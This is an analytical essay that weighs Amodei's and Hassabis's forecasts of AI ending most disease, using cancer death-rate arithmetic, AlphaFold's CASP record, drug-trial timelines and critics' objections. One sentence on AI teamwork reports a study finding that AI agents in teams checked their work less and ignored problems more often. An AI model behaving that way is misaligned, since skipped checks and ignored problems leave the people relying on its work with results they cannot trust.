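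If progress were ten times faster than usual, five to ten years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

His reasons suggest that talent limits discovery, but none of them supports the specific figure of ten. The multiplication also works only if all of biology speeds up tenfold, whereas his premise covers only the major discoveries. If major discoveries drive half of all progress, the other half continues at its old speed, and the two halves add together, then progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast, and ten years produce 55 years' worth.

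Suppose instead that every advance requires discovery and then later work such as testing, that each stage used to take half the time, and that AI makes only discovery ten times faster. An advance then takes 0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the time it used to, so ten years yield about 18 years' worth of progress. Even instant discovery would yield only 20. Amodei gets to 100 by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries. His forecast depends more on that assumption than on the tenfold speedup.

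Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he doesn't claim 100 years of progress in one. These positions are consistent because running more projects at once doesn't make each one faster. If a treatment needs four successive rounds of experiments and each round takes at least a year, no number of AI scientists can finish it in less than four years, but they can run a thousand such projects at the same time.

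### Why he thinks trials could go faster

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on weak drugs rather than on a fixed delay. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so a company needs a large study to show that the benefit is real and worth the harm. A trial can quickly show that a very effective drug works. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators cleared in nine months and, in his view, should have cleared in about two. He assumes a new drug would take roughly a year from start to finish, so a few attempts at each problem would fit within a decade.

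Amodei is right that large effects show up fast. Suppose 1% of people in some age group develop a disease each year, and a trial gives a drug to 5,000 people in that group and a placebo to another 5,000. After a year, about 50 people in the placebo group would have the disease. If the drug prevented 95% of cases, only two or three people taking it would have the disease, and a longer trial wouldn't be needed to show the effect.

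Unlike most drugs, though, the vaccines had the advantage of preventing an infection that develops within days. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, and a drug that stops it from starting might do nothing for trial participants whose disease had already begun. Researchers would then have to treat younger people and wait.

### The predicted results

Amodei's method for each disease is to ask what human scientists would achieve unaided in the next 50 to 100 years, and then to move the date forward. His main predictions for the five to ten years after powerful AI are these:

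| Target | Expected result | His reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all of it | Fast-evolving drug-resistant strains may hold out |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases by embryo screening, and cures for most people who already have one | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may come last |
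| Alzheimer's | Prevention | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Improved treatment | Most seem easier than cancer |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | Conditions rooted in the structure of the brain are harder |
| Lifespan | Doubling, to about 150 years | It may be impossible to know within the decade |

For mental illness there is no measured trend to compress. Amodei guesses that unaided science would cure or prevent most of it within a century, while noting that he is not an expert on psychiatric disease. Cancer is easier to check, because he starts from the 2% yearly fall in its death rate. After n years at that pace, the death rate is 0.98ⁿ of what it was:

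| Years at a 2% yearly fall | Total reduction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 148 | 95% |

Compressing 50 to 100 years of this trend would therefore cut the death rate by 64% to 87%. That fits his phrase "elimination of most cancer" but falls short of the 95% reduction he says seems possible, which would take 148 years at the current pace. Reaching 95% in ten years would require almost 15 times that pace, and reaching it in five would require almost 30 times.

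The cancer death rate would have to drop by about 26% every year to fall by 95% in ten years, and by about 45% every year to fall that far in five. The American Cancer Society projects 626,140 US cancer deaths in 2026 (cited in Shimabukuro, 2026). If the population stayed the same, a 95% cut would leave about 31,000 deaths a year, an 87% cut about 83,000, and ten more years of the old trend about 512,000.

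A steady fall is also unrealistic, because new treatments take time to arrive. If the old trend continued for five years and the new treatments then appeared all at once, the death rate would have to fall by about 44% a year for the remaining five. Part of the existing trend comes from people smoking less, which faster laboratories would not speed up.

The prediction about lifespan cannot be confirmed within the decade it covers. If a 75-year-old began a treatment in 2035 that let people live to 150, the first proof would come in 2110. Amodei acknowledges this in a footnote. He argues that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. He admits that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and that slowing ageing is a different problem.

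A test of the forecast would need a substitute for lifespan itself. Amodei suggests biomarkers, measurable signs of how fast a body is ageing, provided that a drug cannot improve them without slowing ageing. Death rates among older people would be a more reliable measure. An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so it multiplies by about 2.4 between 70 and 80. If a treatment halved the pace of ageing from age 70, the risk would multiply by only about 1.5, and at 80 it would be about 35% lower than for people who did not take the treatment. A large trial could detect that difference within ten years, which would show that ageing had slowed but not that anyone would reach 150.

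### How the wording changed

In his 2024 essay, Amodei counted the decade from the arrival of powerful AI. He estimated that, on an aggressive timeline for AI, the results would come 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that humanity would probably get a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade if it first dealt with the risks of AI. He thought there was a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. He added that many of its effects on society might take a few years longer.

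By August, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026), Amodei was now counting the five to ten years from the present and thought AI could help cure most diseases in that time. That month he also posted that AI companies could best persuade sceptics by actually curing cancer. He wrote that merely saying AI will do it strikes people as a cliché, and that most find it deceptive. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) recalled the post in November in *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것*.

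He repeated the forecast on September 23, after Anthropic's Claude had found a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. This time he attached a different condition. He thought the goal might be possible if people applied AI at every stage of biomedical research and development, according to 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina.

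Amodei gave the boldest version of his forecast on November 10, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's first public sale of shares. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes his next sentence, which includes the condition "if we do this right". That condition applies to an "age of miracles", and it is unclear whether it also applies to the date. The founders' letter to investors was more careful, describing AI as "potentially curing" such diseases.

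Without the condition, the forecast is easier to check because it has a fixed deadline of November 2036. If powerful AI has not arrived by then, the forecast in the video will have failed, but the 2024 forecast will be void because its condition was not met.

Dropping the condition that powerful AI arrives first also makes the forecast much bolder. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and that, if it does, the cures have a 50% chance of following by late 2036. The chance of both is 35%. Anyone who believes the conditional forecast should be less confident in the unconditional one, unless they are nearly certain that powerful AI will arrive soon.

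The goals also changed. As EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out, the 2024 essay set a different goal for each of the four diseases. For heart disease the goal was only better treatment, and for Alzheimer's it was prevention, which would not help most people who already have it. The phrase "relics of the past" covers all four and sets no threshold for any. In 2024 Amodei hoped that disease would one day sound to children the way smallpox or bubonic plague sounds to us. Smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories, but plague still infects people every year, and doctors treat it with antibiotics. Cancer could therefore become like plague by 2036 and still be far more common than smallpox.

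### The objections

Some critics questioned the motives behind such claims. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, compared the video to the claims of Elizabeth Holmes, whom a jury convicted of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos. The biotech executive Rami Elghandour said that making such claims in a share offering reeked "of desperation", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Before the video, Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) quoted a consultant who called the industry's move into health "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play".

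The best reply is that Amodei published nearly the same timescale two years before the offering. Holmes also misled people about what an existing machine could do, while Amodei was making a forecast. But Amodei warned in 2024 that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits, and the purpose of this video was to sell shares. That motive doesn't make the forecast false, but it is a good reason to judge his reasoning by the essay, where he set it out, and to hold him to the version in the video.

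McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to the 2024 essay, gives the most detailed scientific objection, which is that experiments, rather than ideas, hold biology back. Copying a gene and inserting it into a cell, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, can take a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. The price of synthetic DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020.

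Niko McCarty's other point is that biologists often cannot predict what an experiment will show. They can't know whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene until they try it. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 from mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. A "virtual cell", a simulation accurate enough to replace many experiments, would help greatly. But McCarty argues that scientists can't build one without far more experimental data, so lab work has to get faster before simulations can replace it.

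Amodei's defenders can reply that McCarty's remedies are themselves inventions. He suggests replacing *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, and finding cheaper ways to make DNA. A million capable researchers would presumably develop these sooner. This is a good answer, and Amodei never denied that the bottlenecks exist. But developing the new tools would take up part of the decade, and the cures that depend on them would have to come afterward.

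Doctors objected mainly to the time trials take. Constantin reported that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. The American cardiologist Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in health care, also used the word "impossible". Among the other replies Marcus collected, Rich Law wrote that data exist for less than 1% of biology and that a drug needs five to eight years in the clinic. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, thought it more realistic that advanced cancer would become a chronic disease, like HIV.

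If trials take five to eight years, a drug must start them between late 2028 and late 2031 to be approved by November 2036. Anthropic has research partnerships with six organisations and has begun its own drug programmes, but most of this work has not reached human testing, as Ramesh reported in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (2026).

The strongest reply to the doctors comes from Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis. He thinks AI could cut the time to develop a drug from twelve years to seven or eight and double the success rate from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. At that pace, a programme that starts now could deliver a drug in 2033 or 2034. That leaves time for one generation of drugs, about five in six of which would fail, but not for the "few tries" that Amodei's argument requires.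 Lauterbach is probably right about the video, but "impossible" is too strong for the 2024 essay, because the decade it forecasts may not have started yet.

Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought it would be amazing if the prediction came true, but that this was "not likely". He called the map of biology "still largely a blank page" and described randomised proof in humans as the slowest part of the work. He expects progress with AI to be "steady and incremental". Amodei could answer that a huge number of extra biologists would be most useful where the map is blank, and that Ricks is extrapolating from the AI that Lilly can use today. That answers the point about the map, but it doesn't shorten trials that have to wait for slow changes in people's bodies.

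Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said that Vertex had tested about 50 AI companies on a database of 10,000 compounds and that none had independently produced a working drug. Ramesh reports that Leiden called a claim that AI could cure 90% of diseases within seven years "complete BS", but Amodei did not make that claim. Vertex's test also covered specialised tools rather than anything like powerful AI. The results are a reason to doubt that powerful AI for biology has arrived, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen after it does.

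Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* saw no reason for AI to stop at slightly above the smartest humans for five to ten years. Amodei had answered this in a footnote. He expects AI to keep improving itself, but thinks diminishing returns to intelligence will limit the effect. In an interview quoted in the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he similarly told the columnist Ross Douthat that he doubted a "Machine God" would do much better than 100 million geniuses.

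The reply is reasonable, but it is the same argument McCarty makes. To defend the forecast against both faster and slower predictions, Amodei has to argue that experiments limit an AI far smarter than people, yet don't prevent a million AIs slightly smarter than people from speeding biology up tenfold. Both claims could be true, but nobody knows, because nobody has measured where the returns to intelligence start to fall.

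### Has powerful AI arrived?

The decade in the 2024 forecast can't start until somebody decides that powerful AI exists. The systems of December 2026 meet only some parts of the definition.

AI models meet Amodei's standard for intelligence in mathematics, which includes proving unsolved theorems. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. The evidence in biology is weaker. Claude found a possible gene-editing mechanism, which is the right kind of discovery, but one possible mechanism doesn't show that an AI is better than a Nobel laureate. The standard also includes writing extremely good novels, and there is no agreed test for that.

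Today's systems fall short of the best people at using a computer. "Humanity's First Exam" (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

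Whether AI can do long tasks alone, as the definition requires, is harder to judge. In January 2026, Amodei cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust", Jarred Sumner (July 2026) described how Claude had helped to translate about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, but one engineer supervised it throughout. Google DeepMind found that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt (October 2026), "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...".

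AI can already send instructions to laboratory machines, but running a laboratory takes more than that. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose team spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that was not supposed to be there.

The last two properties concern numbers and teamwork. Amodei thought in 2024 that AI systems already worked at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he expected computing clusters large enough for millions of copies by about 2027. The copies can also work together, though not always well. In "Aligning AI Teams", Srinivasan et al. (November 2026) found that agents in teams checked less and ignored problems more often than a single agent did, a pattern also seen in human teams.

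Under a generous reading, 2026 could count as the year powerful AI arrived, which would put the predicted cures between 2031 and 2036. A stricter reading would be that powerful AI has arrived in mathematics and is close in software, but has not arrived in biology, the field the forecast depends on.

### Five questions with dates

The answers to these questions would show well before 2036 whether the forecast is on track. Each question needs a judge or data source that both sides accept in advance.

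1. By December 31, 2028, will an independent evaluator report that an AI system has completed, without human correction, at least half of a set of month-long biology research tasks chosen beforehand? If the answer is still no at the end of 2031, fewer than five years will remain before the video's deadline, which is less than the shortest period in the 2024 forecast.

2. In 2031, will a panel of biologists name at least ten discoveries from 2028 to 2030 that rank with CRISPR or CAR-T? At Amodei's old rate of one a year there should be about three, and ten or more would turn up by chance only about once in 900 times. At his tenfold rate there should be about thirty. This is the most direct test of his central premise, as long as powerful AI has arrived by the end of 2027.

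3. By December 31, 2031, will US regulators have approved at least three new drugs for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease or mental illness within two years of the first person taking them? Amodei's argument allows about one year, so this gives him twice the time he asked for.

4. By December 31, 2033, will a randomised trial of at least 1,000 people without symptoms have found a treatment that halves new diagnoses of Alzheimer's? A yes would answer the doctors' objection for the disease where waiting is hardest to avoid. A no would leave less than three years to find the treatment, test it and give it to everyone at risk.

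5. Will the age-adjusted US cancer death rate fall by more than 5% in any single year up to and including 2033, according to the first figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention? One such year would be more than double the usual fall, though it would not show that a cure was near. If there isn't one, the death rate in 2033 will still be at least 70% of its 2026 level, and reaching a 95% reduction by 2036 would take a fall of about 58% a year for three years.

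## Demis Hassabis, AlphaFold and the end of disease

Hassabis was running Google DeepMind when he made his forecast in a few sentences on television, whereas Amodei set out his in a long essay. Most of the evidence for Hassabis's forecast comes from AlphaFold, the system behind his Nobel Prize. In August 2026 he became chief scientist of Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company (Enikos, *Google*, 2026). He now chairs DeepMind and runs Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind spun out in 2021.

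### What he said

CBS broadcast the *60 Minutes* interview in April 2025. Hassabis said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI could "maybe reduce that down from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks". When the interviewer asked about the end of disease, he replied, "I think that's within reach," and added, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not."

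Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) quoted Hassabis accurately, but its headline kept "could" and dropped "maybe" and "or so". Bizz Buzz misquoted him as saying "most likely in the next ten years". Fanatical Futurist (2025), a commentator's site, wrote that he had indicated AI will end all diseases.

These versions would get very different scores if disease has not ended by 2035. If "maybe" meant 20%, the Brier score would be 0.04, and if "most likely" meant 80%, it would be 0.64. Hassabis has never given a number, and he has not said what would count as the end of disease. It could mean that a cure exists for every illness or that nobody falls ill, which can happen many years apart. The smallpox vaccine dates from 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

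Other people have often stated the ten-year claim for him. Nickson (2026), in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, introduced an interview by saying that Hassabis believed AI could help cure every disease within a decade. Hassabis was more careful in his answers, saying that a drug would still need laboratory tests and clinical trials, whatever the model predicted. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he saw difficult problems ahead but no impossible ones, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

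### The reasoning

Hassabis has two arguments that support each other. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would solve disease along with other problems, and he expects AGI within a few years. He told Fortune that DeepMind's mission was "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else".

The second argument is an analogy with AlphaFold. Finding a protein's shape used to take years of laboratory work, and AlphaFold made it possible to predict the shape by computer. Designing a drug involves a series of similar problems: predicting which molecule will fit a protein, how tightly it will bind, what else in the body it will stick to, and whether it will be poisonous. Each has an enormous number of possible answers, and a laboratory can check any one of them. If a model can learn to predict the answers, chemists can test a few promising molecules instead of thousands.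 Hassabis told Nickson that searching for the "needle in the haystack" accounts for all the time and much of the cost.

The analogy can be checked without waiting for AGI, because AlphaFold has now been in use for more than five years.

### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap, but finding the shape is expensive because it usually means growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, or freezing the protein and imaging it with an electron microscope.

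AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, starts from the order of a protein's amino acids. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and looks for positions in the chain that tend to change together, because these probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from about 170,000 known structures. It predicts the position of every atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

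In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute extended their free database to more than 200 million predicted protein structures. Hassabis calls this "a billion years of PhD time", which is 200 million proteins multiplied by five years each. In this calculation, every prediction counts as much as a finished experiment. The institute rated about 35% of the predictions as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many uses.

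A drug designer can use a protein's structure to see where a molecule might attach. KRAS, a protein that drives many lung, bowel and pancreatic cancers, was considered "undruggable" until 2013, when chemists found a hidden pocket in one mutant form. US regulators approved sotorasib, a drug that fits the pocket, in 2021.

A protein's structure cannot show whether attaching a molecule to it will help the patient. BACE1 is an enzyme that helps make amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its structure had been public since 2000, and the drug company Merck developed a molecule, verubecestat, that blocks it. In a trial of almost 2,000 patients, published in 2018, the drug cut amyloid in the fluid around the brain by more than 60%, but the patients' decline did not slow. The drug had blocked the enzyme as intended, so the theory of the disease or the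 timing of the treatment was wrong.

### The blind contest

The evidence that AlphaFold could predict protein shapes came from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest that biologists have held every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures the laboratories have found but not yet published, or expect to find soon. Competitors get only the order of the amino acids in each protein and must submit their predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, and each entry shows them a group number instead of a name.

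The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is (60 + 85 + 95 + 100) ÷ 4 = 85. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable with experimental results.

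In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative whose structure could serve as a guide. The first AlphaFold had won that category in 2018 with about 59, and the winners in the decade before had scored about 40 or less. In their 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2, John Jumper and colleagues reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

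One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, had spent about ten years trying to work out one protein's structure from X-ray data. With AlphaFold's prediction, his group solved it in half an hour. This was especially convincing because nobody had known the structure, so it could not have leaked.

The result persuaded nearly everyone within days. DeepMind had not chosen the proteins, written the scoring rule or marked the entries. The score had been in use for about twenty years, so biologists knew what ordinary progress looked like, and the gap was far too large to be luck. John Moult, who helped found the contest, said that "in some sense the problem is solved". The words "in some sense" matter because CASP had mostly tested predictions of the shapes of single proteins. It had not tested how proteins move, or whether a predicted shape is good enough for designing a drug.

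### What AlphaFold changed

About four million researchers have used AlphaFold, according to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026). The most direct estimate of its effect on their work comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, a science policy research group that compared scientists who used AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. DeepMind published the main results in November 2025. Users submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and research linked to AlphaFold was twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles.

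The first result suggests that AlphaFold helps people finish experiments, as it did for Lupas, rather than replacing them as one might expect of a prediction tool. But the 40% is probably an overestimate of AlphaFold's own effect, because scientists chose whether to use it, and energetic laboratories tend both to adopt new tools and to publish more. A citation in a clinical article also doesn't mean that the work has led to a treatment.

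Experiments are still necessary. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with raw X-ray data for about 100 proteins. Even in the parts where AlphaFold was most confident, its errors were about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and about 10% of those parts had errors serious enough to mislead a drug designer.

AlphaFold has led to discoveries. In 2024 Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna and its collaborators used it to look for proteins that work together when a sperm meets an egg. Its predictions suggested that a protein called Tmem81 works with two others, a link nobody had made before. The researchers then bred zebrafish without Tmem81 and found that the males were infertile.

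The results for drug design are mixed:

- Felix Wong and colleagues (2022) took AlphaFold structures of 12 essential bacterial proteins and used standard software to predict which of them each antibiotic compound would bind to. The predictions were no better than chance, with an average score of 0.48 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. Using experimental structures did not help much, so the weak point was the software that predicted binding.
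- Jiankun Lyu and colleagues (2024) searched huge libraries of molecules for ones that would bind to two proteins in the brain. The search worked as well with AlphaFold's structures as with experimental ones. About half of the molecules they then tested bound to one protein, and about a quarter to the other.
- Feng Ren and colleagues (2023) used an AlphaFold structure to find a molecule that binds to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. It took 30 days and only seven synthesised compounds, but the first molecule bound weakly, and it was a starting point for a drug rather than a drug.

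AlphaFold can save some drug projects the time needed to find a protein structure, but many projects already had one.

### How much time faster design would save

In *60 Minutes* Hassabis said that it takes ten years to "design" a drug. Ten years is roughly the time from the start of a project to an approved medicine, and most of it is not design. Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly estimated the length of each stage, and the chance of passing it, in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010):

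| Stage | Years | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Turn it into a promising series | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improve the best molecules | 2.0 | 85% |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I trial (mostly safety, in a few people) | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II trial (first real test of benefit) | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III trial (large comparison) | 2.5 | 70% |
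| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 91% |

The stages add up to 13.5 years, of which the first three, the design stages, take 4.5. If AI eliminated them, a drug would still take nine years. The figures are old, and some stages have changed, but they contradict Hassabis's remark to Nickson that the search takes all the time. Nickson made the same point, telling viewers that if the search took weeks and validation still took ten years, a cure would still be ten years away.

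Better design could also save time by reducing failures. By these estimates, a drug that enters human trials has about a 12% chance of approval (0.54 × 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91). If AI designed molecules so safe that they all passed Phase I, the chance would rise to about 22%. Two out of three would still fail in Phase II, many of them as verubecestat did, by doing what the chemists intended without helping patients. To end disease, AI would have to be much better than people at choosing which proteins to target.

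### The first trial of an Isomorphic drug

At least one promise can be checked, because Isomorphic Labs has given a date for its first human trial. In January 2025 Hassabis told an audience at Davos that he hoped to have "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year" and said "that's the plan", according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025).

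That July the company's president at the time, Colin Murdoch, said that it was hiring for trials and "getting very close", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*. Murdoch hoped that one day staff would name a disease, "click a button and out pops the design for a drug". No trial had begun by the end of the year. In January 2026, again at Davos, Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026), so the expected wait was no shorter than it had been a year earlier.

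The company will probably miss the new date too. On November 2 Murdoch's successor, Max Jaderberg, said that the company was in its "first innings" and that its drugs were still in preclinical work, meaning tests outside people, according to Dina's *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (2026). On November 17 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion and that its preclinical results were "setting the stage for clinical entry", but it gave no start date. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) noted that no Isomorphic drug had entered trials.

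A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the US must apply to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days. A US trial could start in 2026 only if the company applied by about December 1. Some other countries have quicker procedures, so a trial there could still start in December after a later application.

The delay is better evidence about speed than about whether AI can end disease. By Paul and colleagues' figures, a project takes 5.5 years to reach its first trial in people. A trial in early 2027 would come a little over five years after Isomorphic's founding, which is about the ordinary pace. But the company spent much of that time building its tools, and its next drugs may come faster. At the ordinary pace the remaining stages take eight years, so a drug that entered trials in early 2027 would be approved in early 2035, shortly before Hassabis's decade ends in April.

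### From one solved problem to every disease

The record since 2020 is the best evidence for the analogy, because researchers have begun to make progress on several of the next problems. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug-like molecules. Isomorphic Labs' newer system, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026). In February 2026 the company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how molecules fit proteins unlike those in its training data.

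Sotorasib supports Amodei's argument that strong drugs can get through trials quickly. The first patient took it in 2018, and it was approved less than three years later. If AI produced many drugs against targets as clear as KRAS, an estimate of eight years would be too pessimistic.

Sotorasib made an undruggable protein druggable, which was a great achievement, but it did not end even the type of lung cancer it treats. In the trial that led to its approval, it shrank tumours in about 37% of patients, and half of all patients saw their cancer progress, or died, within about seven months.

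The objection to the analogy is that AlphaFold had advantages most of medicine lacks. The problem was precisely defined, and a protein's sequence usually contains enough information to determine its shape. Biologists had also spent fifty years putting experimentally determined structures into one public archive. No comparable archive exists for whether blocking a given protein will help a patient. US regulators have approved only about 2,000 distinct drugs in their history. Each new answer can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies don't publish everything they learn from failures.

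Even purely chemical questions have been harder than predicting structure. In 2024 CASP asked teams to rank drug-like molecules by how tightly they bind. The best ranking had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the measured one, where 1 would be a perfect match, and giving teams the real structures did not improve the results. IsoDDE came later and may do much better, but predicting a molecule's effect on a whole person is harder still.

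Human genetics partly fills the gap in the data. If people born with a weak version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks that gene's protein will probably help. Millions of people have now had their DNA read. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs whose targets had genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from first trials to approval. An AI that chose targets well could use this evidence far more fully than people have. But if 10% of drugs without genetic support succeed, only 26% of those with it would, so most would still fail.

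Hassabis concedes much of this. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in December 2026, he said that scarce drug data and slow trials were limits, and that fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, would see breakthroughs first, 虎嗅网 reported. He also said that AI still could not come up with an original conjecture on the level of the Riemann hypothesis. In the *60 Minutes* interview, he had similarly told CBS News that AI could not yet produce "a new hypothesis that has not been thought of before". Finding the cause of a poorly understood disease often requires such a hypothesis. His forecast therefore depends heavily on his first argument, that AGI will soon supply what AlphaFold lacks.

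The number of diseases also makes the ten-year date hard to meet, even if AGI arrives soon. About 95% of the roughly 7,000 rare diseases, or 6,650, have no approved treatment. US regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year. At one drug per disease, treating those 6,650 diseases would take 133 years, or about 13 at ten times the pace. Some drugs work for several diseases, and gene editing may make it possible to adapt one treatment to many. But many new drugs are for diseases that already have one, and most treatments are not cures.

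There is a strong case that AI will speed up drug design, but only a weak one that it will end disease by 2035. Good Phase II results would do the most to strengthen the weaker case, because Phase II trials test whether a drug helps patients. If Isomorphic's first drugs enter trials in 2027, those results should arrive around 2031. At the historical pass rate of 34%, the chance of six or more of the first eight drugs passing is only about 2%, so that outcome would be good evidence that AI had become better at choosing disease targets as well as at designing drugs that act on them.

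## Drugs discovered with AI and their results in trials

Isomorphic Labs has not yet tested a drug in people, but other companies have been running trials of drugs they found with AI since about 2015, so there are some results to compare with the biology forecasts. By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to the *AI drug pipeline tracker* from the news site AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA is reviewing, though people disagree about whether AI discovered it.

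### How many drugs get through trials

AIAIAI.FYI reproduces the FDA's own rough figures for the three phases of human trials:

| Phase | People | Main question | Usual length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

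Out of 1,000 drugs that enter Phase I, about 700 would reach Phase II, 231 would reach Phase III, and 58 to 69 would reach regulatory review, or roughly 6%. The next table uses the middle of the Phase III range, 27.5%, and shows how the numbers change if AI raises the success rate in one phase or both:

| | Pass Phase I | Pass Phase II | Pass Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rates | 700 | 231 | 64 |
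| Phase I success rises to 85% | 850 | 281 | 77 |
| Phase II success rises to 50% | 700 | 350 | 96 |
| Both | 850 | 425 | 117 |

The improvement in Phase I increases the number of successful drugs by about 21%, and the improvement in Phase II increases it by about 52%. Even if every drug passed Phase I, 91 would reach review, fewer than the 96 that would if half of those entering Phase II passed it.

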